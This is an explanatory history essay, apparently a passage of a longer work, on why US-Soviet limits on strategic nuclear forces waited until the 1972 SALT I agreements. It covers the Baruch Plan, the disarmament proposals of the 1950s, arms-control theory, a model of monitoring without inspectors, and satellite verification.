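# Why Limits on Superpower Nuclear Forces Waited Until 1972

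## What was agreed in May 1972, and what counts as a delay

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements to limit the nuclear forces their countries could use against each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, which had opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

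The signing came almost 27 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the two governments had put forward disarmament plans and signed several nuclear treaties, but neither had accepted a limit on its own long-range arsenal. Some of the many explanations for the wait are about why no deal was possible in, say, 1955, and others are about why it came in 1972 and not in 1969. Sorting them requires knowing fairly exactly what the two governments agreed to and when the wait began.

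### The weapons

Strategic forces are nuclear weapons able to reach the other superpower's homeland. Woolf (2009), in *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces*, lists the three American kinds: long-range missiles on U.S. territory, long-range missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers that can reach Soviet targets from American bases. This combination began without an overall plan, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* attributes it largely to each military service wanting a share of the arsenal.

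Intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, are based on land, usually in silos, which are hardened shafts in the ground. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles, or SLBMs, are fired from tubes in a submarine's hull. Silos and tubes are both launchers, and the negotiators of 1972 counted launchers rather than missiles or warheads.

An ABM system defends against these missiles with radars that track incoming warheads, interceptor missiles that try to destroy them, and launchers for the interceptors. One way to defeat such a system is to send more warheads than it has interceptors, and the cheapest way to do that is to put several warheads on one missile. Warheads that can each fly to their own target are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs.

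The two sides disagreed about which weapons were "strategic". According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, an official American narrative hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet delegation wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That would have included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but not the Soviet medium-range missiles that threatened Western Europe. The Americans insisted on counting only intercontinental systems. The 1972 agreements followed the American definition, mostly by omitting other weapons.

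### The terms

The ABM Treaty let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of ICBM silos. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometers and could hold up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. The centers had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that the two defenses could not merge into a larger one. The rules for radars were the most intricate, since a network of large radars could become the base for a nationwide system. Around the capital, ABM radars had to fit into six complexes, each no more than three kilometers across. At the silo field, a country could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones. The negotiators defined "smaller" by multiplying a radar's average power in watts by its antenna area in square meters and setting the limit at three million.

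The treaty also banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land-based launchers, and it barred both sides from upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002. A 1974 protocol reduced the number of ABM deployment areas allowed to each side from two to one.

Very little of what the treaty forbade existed yet. The State Department (1972) described the effects on each site in the letter that sent both agreements to Nixon on 10 June 1972. The Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow. The United States could keep the one it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to give up a second it had started near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Neither country had begun work on the other area that the treaty allowed it. The full American program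 had called for twelve complexes, but the cap of 200 interceptors ruled out a system of that size. At best, 200 interceptors with one warhead each could stop 200 incoming warheads, and the smaller of the two missile forces had 1,710 launchers. The official summary in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* also concludes that each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

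Oddly, the Interim Agreement does not contain its best-known numbers, the totals of ICBMs. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) shows that Article I forbids both parties to start building fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. The totals come from the State Department's letter, which gives 1,054 launchers for the United States, with none under construction, and for the Soviet Union a number "estimated to be about 1,618". The Soviet figure is therefore an American estimate, and published figures vary. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* repeats 1,618, while the same organization's anniversary article, *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019), gives 1,607.

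The two sides did write down numbers for submarines, in a protocol. Each had a base level and a higher ceiling, and could exceed the base level only by scrapping an old launcher for every new one.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
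| ABM interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| Heavy bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads per offensive missile | no limit | no limit |

The ceilings make the forces look larger than they could become because of the exchange rule. The United States could reach 710 submarine tubes only by retiring 54 old ICBMs, leaving it with 1,000 silos and the same total of 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union could add 210 tubes, but it had to start dismantling old launchers by the time the submarine with the 741st tube began sea trials. The Americans estimated the Soviet total at about 2,358 launchers, 38 percent more than their own.

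Another article barred both sides from converting silos for light or older missiles into silos for modern heavy ones. In practice, "heavy" meant the Soviet SS-9, the largest missile in either arsenal and the one that most worried Washington. Silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The delegations never agreed on what a heavy missile was, so the Americans put their own definition on the record.

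The agreement left out at least as much as it limited. It did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more, or the number of warheads, where MIRVs were giving the United States a lead. According to the State Department's letter, the United States could convert its silos to the Minuteman III and its submarines to the Poseidon, the two missiles that carried MIRVs. Replacing one warhead with three did not change the number of launchers, which was what the agreement limited. Mobile ICBMs were also outside the freeze, although the American delegation declared that deploying them would go against the freeze's purpose. The two sides also disagreed about British and French submarines. The Soviet Union claimed the right to build more submarines if America's allies did, and the United States twice rejected the claim.

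Everyone involved regarded the Interim Agreement as provisional. On 9 May 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated formally that if no fuller agreement on offensive weapons followed within five years, the United States might have grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in August, Congress authorized the Interim Agreement in September, and both entered into force on 3 October 1972.

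### When the waiting began

The superpowers had made several nuclear agreements before SALT I. Between 1959 and 1968 they signed treaties that kept nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and out of orbit, ended their tests everywhere except underground, and restricted the spread of the bomb to other countries. They also set up the hot line between Washington and Moscow. The lists in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* and the Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva Summit. Key nuclear arms control treaties signed by US and USSR* also include a 1967 Latin American treaty that closed the region to nuclear weapons. None of these agreements required either superpower to have fewer missiles.

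The road to an agreement that did so looks like this, for the most part as the official narrative tells it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 1964 | President Lyndon Johnson proposes that both sides explore a freeze of strategic forces |
| By 1966 | The Soviet Union begins to deploy an ABM system around Moscow; China tests a nuclear missile |
| March 1967 | Johnson announces that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, is willing to begin discussions |
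| 18 September 1967 | The United States announces a "thin" ABM system of its own |
| 1 July 1968 | Johnson announces that the two governments have agreed to hold talks |
| 20 August 1968 | The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia begins and postpones the talks |
| 20 January 1969 | Nixon takes office; Moscow repeats that it is willing to talk; a long American review follows |
| 17 November 1969 | SALT I opens in Helsinki |
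| April 1970 | The main negotiations open in Vienna |
| 20 May 1971 | Both governments announce that they will work out an ABM treaty together with some limits on offensive weapons |
| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign both agreements |

The delay is usually counted from 1945, which makes it almost 27 years. For the first four of those years, however, only the United States had the bomb, so a deal could not have limited two arsenals. One side would have had to give up the bomb and the other to promise not to build it. Counted from the first Soviet test, in August 1949, the delay was a little under 23 years.

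Even that count may overstate the delay, because a bomb is not a strategic force until something can carry it to the other country. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) force tables begin in 1946 for American strategic forces and only in 1956 for Soviet ones, which suggests that the two sides had comparable forces to limit for about 16 years before they limited any. The Interim Agreement dealt mainly with ICBMs and did not cover bombers. The same tables list ICBMs from 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, so by that measure the delay was about 12 years.

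By the shortest defensible count, the delay lasted eight years and four months, from Johnson's remarks of 21 January 1964 to the Moscow signing. Earlier proposals had included strategic weapons, but always as one part of general disarmament. Johnson's *Radio and Television Remarks on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964) asked both sides to explore a separate freeze on the numbers and kinds of strategic vehicles, "whether planes or missiles", offensive or defensive. Six months later, a British minister told the House of Commons that "the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

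That count also has a problem, because it compares two different freezes. The one Johnson proposed in 1964 would have covered bombers and stopped the improvement of missiles, and the one Nixon signed did neither. The 1972 agreement therefore ended the wait for a narrower freeze, but not for the one proposed in 1964.

The best starting date depends on the question. The 27-year figure fits the reasonable question of why nobody stopped the nuclear competition before it grew. For the question of why two governments with missiles pointed at each other took so long to cap them, 1960 or 1964 is a better start, and explanations based on the 1940s add little.

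### Three kinds of cause

The explanations also involve three different kinds of cause. A *necessary condition* is one without which no deal was possible, whoever was in office and however hard they tried. A *contributing factor* made a deal more likely, or more attractive to one side, but the two governments might have reached one without it. A *timing event* changed the date of a deal that was already coming, or delayed the talks that would lead to one.

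Claims that a condition was necessary are the most ambitious and the easiest to refute, since one credible case of the two sides agreeing, or nearly agreeing, without it is enough. If a deal needed several conditions, it could not come before the last of them was in place, and contributing factors and timing events have to explain any time that passed after that.

The invasion of Czechoslovakia is the clearest example of a timing event. Johnson had announced seven weeks earlier that there would be talks. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* reports that their opening then slipped from the fall of 1968 to the late fall of 1969, with the American election and the new administration's review adding to the delay. The signing may not have slipped by a year too, since talks that start earlier can also last longer. Such events can also affect the terms of an agreement. During this delay, for example,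 the United States successfully tested MIRVs, according to the same entry.

It also matters which deal an explanation is about. Monitoring a freeze on the kinds of missile is harder than counting silos, so a condition for Johnson's proposal was not necessarily a condition for the Interim Agreement. SALT I is a single case, and nearly everything about the rivalry changed between 1945 and 1972, much of it at the same time, so the fact that something was present in 1972 but not in 1950 is very weak evidence that it mattered. Earlier failed attempts and records of what the decision-makers cared about are stronger evidence.

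There are several possible explanations for the delay. One is that the early proposals asked for too much by tying limits on long-range weapons to the disarmament of everything else. Another is that for years neither side could check on the other by means both would accept. A third is that Moscow would not agree to a freeze that kept it in second place. Another explanation involves missile defense, which both governments came to see as a danger to avoid, possibly through private meetings between American and Soviet scientists. Political interruptions, including Vietnam and Czechoslovakia, may also have played a part, as may the arrival of MIRVs, which affected what each side could gain from a limit on launchers. The last possible explanation is China, which had its own bomb, was in a dispute with Moscow and, by 1971, had invited Nixon to visit.

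## Disarmament and arms limitation: why the proposals of 1946 to 1960 failed

For about fifteen years after Hiroshima, governments that wanted to act on nuclear weapons mostly proposed to abolish them. Disarmament means getting rid of weapons or cutting them deeply. Under arms limitation, both sides keep their weapons but accept caps that make deterrence steadier, so that neither has much reason to strike first in a crisis. The 1972 agreements were arms limitation, but almost everything the United States and the Soviet Union offered each other before 1960 was disarmament, usually combined with proposals on armies and foreign bases.

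People at the time used "disarmament" and "arms control" loosely. In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) defined disarmament as measures that significantly lower the levels of arms, and arms control as steps that make an accidental or miscalculated war less likely, or a nuclear war less frightful. But they said they would mostly call both "arms control".

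A country can gain more by cheating on disarmament than on arms limitation. If two countries have promised to own no bombs, one that hides twenty has a monopoly, whereas twenty hidden missiles change very little when each country openly owns a thousand. Abolition therefore needs far more inspection than a cap does, and the Soviet government strongly opposed letting in foreign inspectors.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of its steps

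In January 1946 the United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find a way of eliminating atomic weapons. That winter, a panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the basis of the American position. The panel started from a weakness of inspection. As a House committee's 1972 history of the negotiations (hosted by govinfo) explains, an inspector who visits a reactor can see what it does but not what its owner intends. The panel therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants everywhere. Any national mine or plant of that kind would then be a violation in itself, whatever its owner's motives.

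Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had appointed to the Commission, presented a stricter version on 14 June 1946. He dropped international ownership of mines, which mining interests had opposed, and added "condign punishments" for violators. No great power would have been able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. Much of the later argument was about the veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider it probably worthless in practice, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

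The order of the steps mattered more. In the speech, which appears as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once a control system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place. He gave no date. Put together with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the sequence ran roughly like this:

| Step | Soviet Union gives | United States gives | If the plan collapses here |
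|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on a charter | Nothing yet | Some theoretical information | American monopoly intact |
| Ratification | Its right to build a bomb; its veto over punishment | Its own veto; a promise to disarm later | American monopoly intact |
| World survey of uranium and thorium | Access for inspectors; the size and place of its ores | The same facts about its own ores | Monopoly intact, and Washington knows more about the Soviet program |
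| Authority takes over dangerous plants | Whatever plants it has | National control of its plants, on a schedule still to be negotiated | The working plants are still on American soil |
| Control declared effective | Nothing more | Bomb production, then the bombs | No national bombs, but only Americans have built one |

In nearly every row, a breakdown leaves the United States ahead. The American planners knew this. If the plan failed during the transition, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson pointed out in his accompanying letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began operating.

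Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the order indefensible. In a letter to the president, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The survey would have covered every country, including the United States, but everyone already knew that the Americans had the bomb, and no one outside the Soviet Union knew how close the Soviets were to building one.

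The American order also had a respectable argument in its favor. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the bomb in one step would have left the Soviets stronger. Oppenheimer's panel had not wanted to write about stages, because its members thought it bad tactics to build distrust into the plan. According to the House committee's history, Acheson's committee insisted on including them. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

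On 22 August, two months after Baruch's speech, even the American delegation was still trying to work out what a "stage" was. Minutes in the *Department of State Atomic Energy Files* record an admiral complaining that people were confusing stages in setting up the authority with stages in the Commission's own work.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had replied to Baruch on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons. They would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A later agreement would establish international control. If the process had broken down after the third month, the United States would have had no bombs and there would have been no inspectors on Soviet soil. The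 Soviet delegation accepted that nothing guaranteed the later agreement. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

Under each order, one side had to give up its main asset while the other could still withdraw. A compromise such as an early halt to American bomb-making would also have needed inspection. The physicist Richard Tolman, who advised the American delegation, considered such a halt in 1946. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 14: Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012) recounts that he expected the Soviets to answer that production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had a large stockpile. The Americans had very few bombs, but Moscow could not check.

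On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that Gromyko was still asking for an early ban that morning. The majority wanted any ban to be part of one comprehensive control treaty. The plan faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council and went no further.

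As the talks dragged on, the two sides came slightly closer on inspection than on whether the ban or international control should come first. The Soviet delegation accepted "periodic inspections" of declared plants but no resident inspectors, and it offered almost nothing on hidden plants. In January 1952 it gave way on the order. An Eisenhower Library chronology, hosted by ICAAD, lists a Soviet proposal for the ban and "strict international control" to take effect at the same time, provided that the control body did not interfere in countries' domestic affairs. No agreement followed, which suggests that inspection was the harder problem.

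### 1955: a Soviet concession and an American retreat

After Stalin's death in 1953 the Soviet position began to change. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation to a UN disarmament subcommittee proposed a plan that, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, adopted the Western position on the size of armies, the timing of nuclear disarmament and a single control body. The cuts would come in two stages of a year each. Countries would stop nuclear tests in the first stage and close all their foreign bases by the end of 1957, which would have been a much greater loss for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Inspectors at ports, railway junctions, highways and airfields would watch for preparations for a surprise attack.

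For years the Soviet Union had called for a simple ban on the bomb, but in this plan it conceded that a country could make nuclear weapons in secret whatever the inspectors did, and that an agreement which claimed otherwise would "create a false sense of security". This was indeed true, and verification was getting harder. In 1946 an international authority might have hoped to keep track of nearly all the uranium in the world. But the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and passed 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. No inspector could reconstruct years of past production closely enough to be sure that a few dozen bombs had not gone missing. The plan still called for complete nuclear disarmament, even though the Soviet Union had conceded that no one could verify it.

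The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said on 12 May that he was "gratified" to see so many Western ideas in the Soviet proposal. Six days later the Western delegations suspended the talks, over Soviet objections, until after a summit in Geneva that July. At the summit, President Dwight Eisenhower did not take up the Soviet proposal. He instead proposed Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air.

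Open Skies did not require either side to scrap any weapons. It put inspection first and left disarmament as a possible later step, an extreme version of the sequence the United States had proposed in 1946. The Soviet leaders regarded it as spying, and they had some reason to object, because travelers could already see much of the United States while secrecy hid both Soviet military strengths and weaknesses. In November 1956 the Soviet Union offered a smaller version, with aerial photography up to 800 kilometers on either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. That zone left out the whole United States and most of the Soviet Union, and the offer set no starting date.

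On 6 September 1955 Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had held before the summit, which meant the United States no longer stood by the terms the Soviet Union had just moved toward. He called for more research on control and cited the difficulties the Soviets themselves had raised in May.

In March 1956 the Soviets proposed cutting conventional forces without waiting for nuclear disarmament. They added three steps that could go ahead separately: an end to thermonuclear tests, a ban on atomic weapons for troops in Germany, and cuts of up to 15 percent in military budgets. Gromyko gave the "asked for too much" explanation directly, saying that linking conventional and atomic disarmament "has been a serious trouble on the way to agreement". But by November nuclear disarmament was back in the Soviet plan, and none of the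 separate steps would have capped bombers or missiles.

### General and complete disarmament

In September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, asked the UN General Assembly to back general and complete disarmament, under which every country would disband its armed forces within four years and keep only police. Armies would shrink first, then the remaining troops and all foreign bases would go, and nuclear weapons and missiles would go last. Inspectors would gain access as disarmament proceeded, but would have full access only at the end. The Assembly unanimously endorsed the goal that November, but its resolution did not commit any country to a first step.

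The Ten-Nation Committee, with five members from each alliance, opened in Geneva on 15 March 1960 to negotiate disarmament. The Western plan began with an inspection body and ceilings on troops and had no fixed date for its last stage. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. In early June the Soviet government revised its plan so that countries would destroy every means of delivering nuclear weapons and close their foreign bases in the first stage. The United States was ahead in long-range bombers and depended on its bases, so the plan, like Gromyko's 1946 proposal, would have removed the American advantage first. The Soviet bloc's delegates walked out on 27 June, just before the United States could present a revised plan.

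### Sincere or for show

Two explanations fit this record. The governments may have meant what they proposed but failed to solve the problems of inspection and the order in which steps would be taken. Or each may have drafted terms that it expected the other to refuse, so that it could take credit for offering them. The texts alone are not enough to tell which is right, because a government that fears being cheated and a government that wants a refusal will both write plans in which the other side goes first. Private records are better evidence, and so is what a government did when its rival accepted its terms.

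Private records from 1946 give good reason to doubt that the Soviet leaders wanted an agreement. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway's study for the Wilson Center, examines Stalin's cables with Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the delegation looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on international control, and he suggested adding a point about inspection bodies. Stalin approved it two days later. The Soviets thus added inspection to their proposal in response to bad publicity. Holloway concludes that the leaders' close attention to the wording does not show that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Andrei Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his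 own bomb. Such a late recollection deserves some caution, but the crash program to build the bomb, which Stalin had ordered in August 1945, supports it.

The American record is more mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the panel behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed in its plan. But they also find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and that Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required the United States to give up nothing substantial. They conclude that failure was "overdetermined". This seems right, and it weakens the case for blaming the sequence. A fairer sequence was probably necessary for agreement in 1946, but it would not have been enough, because Stalin was set on a bomb. Better inspection procedures would not have helped much either, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure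 Washington would have exposed Soviet weaknesses to an enemy. Political scientists have since modeled this dilemma formally.

The 1955 case is harder to judge. Bloomfield and colleagues, who had no access to Soviet archives, allowed that the May plan may have been a tactic to calm the West and slow West German rearmament. They also concluded that "the full measure of Soviet policy was never actually taken", because no Western government tested it. The Soviets came closer that year than either side did at any other time in the period to accepting what the other had asked for, and the United States responded by withdrawing the request. This makes the United States look insincere, but the Soviets had not accepted the Western view of inspection, and the problem of hidden bombs was real. A government could have sincerely held a position in April and concluded by September that it no longer made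 sense.

Khrushchev's 1959 plan is the easiest of the proposals to interpret as propaganda. It called for abolishing every army in the world by 1963, and it is hard to believe that anyone in Moscow expected that to happen.

### A different goal

While the diplomats were in Geneva, a group of mostly academic writers was giving up on abolition. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, groups the three as classical theorists of "stability", who argued that negotiations could make the balance of terror between the superpowers safer.

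Their argument begins with what a leader fears in a crisis. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, whoever waits may lose the means to retaliate, so both have a reason to fire early even if neither wants a war. If the missiles are on submarines that the enemy cannot find, a first strike no longer saves the attacker from retaliation, and both leaders can wait. On this view, the weapons most worth limiting are those that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, such as large, accurate land-based missiles and defenses against missiles. This can sound perverse, because it makes a system that shields a city from attack dangerous and a submarine that can destroy one reassuring. Deep cuts may even make matters worse, since a small force is easier to destroy in a single strike and a few weapons hidden by the other side would matter more.

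Not everyone accepted this, then or later. *The Purposes of Arms Control* collects the main objections. Many weapons are not clearly stabilizing or destabilizing, and a government may not be able to tell which kind its rival is building. If nuclear weapons already rule out war between the great powers, adjusting the details may matter little. Advocates of disarmament argue that if deterrence fails, a well-designed balance will be no comfort. Negotiators may also care more about gaining an advantage than about stability, as some of Nixon's officials did after 1969.

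The theory gave governments a reason to want an agreement that left thousands of weapons in place. The Soviets had already suggested partial measures in 1956, but as steps toward disarmament or ways to reduce tension. Schelling, Halperin and Bull thought a balance in which both sides kept the bomb was worth negotiating for in its own right. Such an agreement could cover a few large, countable things and leave out armies, bases and old stocks of uranium. Diplomats were slower to change, since both governments presented new plans for general and complete disarmament in 1962, two years before Johnson proposed his separate freeze.

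The proposals of these years explain the early part of the delay quite well. Every plan that would have limited long-range weapons also demanded a concession that one side would not make, and most depended on inspectors in places where the Soviet government would not allow them. A deal probably required separating strategic forces from the rest of disarmament, since no proposal that kept them together came close to producing one. But in 1950 the Soviet Union had hardly any strategic forces for a narrower proposal to limit. Overly ambitious proposals also cannot explain the twelve years between the walkout in Geneva and the signing in Moscow, since the Soviet government rejected even Johnson's freeze, which would have left armies, foreign bases and existing bombs in place.

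## Monitoring without inspectors: satellites and the failed freeze of 1964

Johnson's freeze was far less ambitious than abolition, but it would still have put foreign inspectors in Soviet factories. The Interim Agreement of 1972 required no inspectors because each government could count the other's launchers by satellite. But American satellites had already been photographing the Soviet Union for more than three years when Johnson made his offer, which is a problem for the simplest version of the monitoring explanation, that the superpowers made a deal once they had satellites.

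### Why a country with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors

An inspector who visits a missile base to look for forbidden missiles also learns how well guarded the base is and what else it holds. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off. An arms agreement must reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating. But if it reveals too much, one side may do better by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the agreement. For some weapons, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much.

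Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about what France would conclude from the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1951 the CIA saw the same problem for the United States, since more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to conceal things but would also give away more American secrets. A 1963 paper for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Coe and Vaynman cite in their appendix, attributed Soviet objections mainly to a fear that inspectors would find targets for a first strike.

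Countries can limit arms without inspectors if they limit only what outsiders can see for themselves. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, because the country that accepts the limit stays closed to inspectors. The interwar naval treaties were closed deals. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in open yards, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Talks on limiting armies and air forces, which were much harder to count from outside, produced nothing.

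### When a deal without inspectors is possible

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states that divide something of value in every period. One of them can secretly try to arm, and the other watches. (They find much the same result when both can arm.) In slightly simplified notation, a closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It equals the chance of getting new weapons times what they would add to the cheat's prospects, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheat can expect to lose. It equals the chance that the cheating comes to light times S, the most that the watching state can offer for good behavior and later take away. Cheating comes to light if the watching state detects it, or if it succeeds and the new weapons become obvious.

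| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a benefit in the next period counts today | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapons | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the watching state, using only its own means, detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | 0.1, then 0.6 |
| k | Cost of one period of effort | 0.2 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the weapons | 8 |
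| V | What it can expect if the deal collapses before then | 3 |
| S | What the two states together gain by keeping the deal | 1 |

S is calculated from the other values. If a benefit of 1 in every period loses a tenth of its value with each period of waiting, the benefits are worth 10 in total. Suppose that without a deal the watching state can expect 6 and the arming state 3. An arms race or a war then wastes the remaining 1, which a deal would save.

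With these numbers the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3) − 0.2, or 0.25. If the watching state has poor intelligence and detects only one attempt in ten, the expected loss is 0.9 × [0.1 + (0.1 × 0.9)] × 1, or 0.171. This is less than the temptation, so there is no deal. If better satellites raise the detection rate to 0.6, the expected loss rises to 0.576 and a deal becomes possible. The threshold is a detection rate of about 0.2, so an agreement can work even if the watching state misses most attempts in any one period.

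The same result appears in the terms each state would accept. With poor detection, the arming state would need a share worth about 4.5 to keep to the deal, but the watching state would do better to end the deal than to offer more than 4. With good detection, a share of about 3.4 is enough.

The condition depends on the gain from cheating as well as on detection. If the new weapons were worth 6 to the cheat instead of 8, the temptation would fall to 0.07, and the original poor intelligence would be good enough. A cap needs less monitoring than abolition because a state gains less by cheating on it.

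Inspectors would raise the detection rate too, but by giving the watching state more knowledge of its rival, they might also raise what it could expect from a conflict. In this example, a rise from 6 to anything above about 6.7 would make an agreement impossible, even if the inspectors caught every attempt to cheat. We cannot use the model to find the values Soviet or American leaders had in mind, but it shows why they might have refused inspections and then accepted satellites without trusting each other more than before.

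### What Washington wanted to freeze in 1964

In his message of January 1964, Johnson proposed a "verified" freeze but did not explain how to verify it. American officials spent the next seven months on the details. The plan covered long-range land-based missiles, sea-based missiles, medium-range missiles, heavy and medium bombers, and missile defenses. Both countries would stop producing these weapons and their main parts and would not develop new types. They could replace worn-out missiles one for one and fire an agreed number each year for training.

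A satellite can photograph a factory roof, but not the production line under it. The plan therefore needed inspectors to visit plants that had closed or switched to other work, and to return unannounced. They would also watch the plants that still made replacements, confirm that countries destroyed the old missiles, and examine space rockets before launch, since a space program could disguise missile tests. The Americans did not ask for an inventory of existing weapons, which had caused trouble in earlier talks.

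The plan went to the Committee of Principals, the group of senior officials who settled American positions on arms control. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions* from its meeting in June 1964, four issues were still open:

- what controls to apply to launchers;
- how far to restrict research, development and the testing of prototypes;
- which ABM systems the freeze would cover;
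- whether spot inspections also required surveillance from the air.

The Principals approved the paper anyway. They also asked for a classified annex for the White House on how intelligence could help verify the freeze, and on the risk of compromising its sources.

U.S. agencies disagreed more deeply about how far to trust that intelligence. In a history of its work under Johnson, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called American intelligence on strategic weapons "excellent" and said the agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on it. The American delegation went to Geneva without saying how many inspections it wanted, partly because of this dispute and partly to leave room for bargaining.

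Washington probably would not have accepted its own terms. American officials feared that Soviet inspectors who checked re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry the warheads, would learn about warhead design and the devices that helped warheads get past defenses. In June the Principals had kept re-entry vehicles off the list of parts to control. Coe and Vaynman found that officials eventually decided against inspections of such plants, but also believed they could not assess Soviet compliance without more access. A senior official told the historian John Newhouse, whom they quote, that inspection "was really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians".

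The Soviet delegation complained from the start that the freeze would allow the multilateral force, a nuclear force that the United States wanted to set up within NATO, and that it left out tactical missiles. But the delegation mostly withheld judgment until August, when the Americans presented their inspection terms, which it rejected as excessive. In private the Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted that something might be possible if the Americans dropped inspection, but he offered no proposal of his own.

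### What satellites could count, and how the 1972 texts protected them

The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, part of a program named Corona, returned its film in August 1960. An aircraft caught the capsule over the Pacific as it came down by parachute. Those first pictures showed objects as small as about 12 meters across. By the late 1960s Corona's pictures showed objects as small as about two meters across, and other satellites took closer pictures of selected sites.

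These cameras were well suited to spotting ICBM silos. To build a silo, a country had to dig a deep shaft, pour a great deal of concrete and lay roads around the site. The work took many months, so if cloud hid a site on one pass, a satellite could photograph it on a later one. Large ABM radars took years to build. Missile submarines came from a few shipyards and eventually had to go to sea, so they could be counted as they left.

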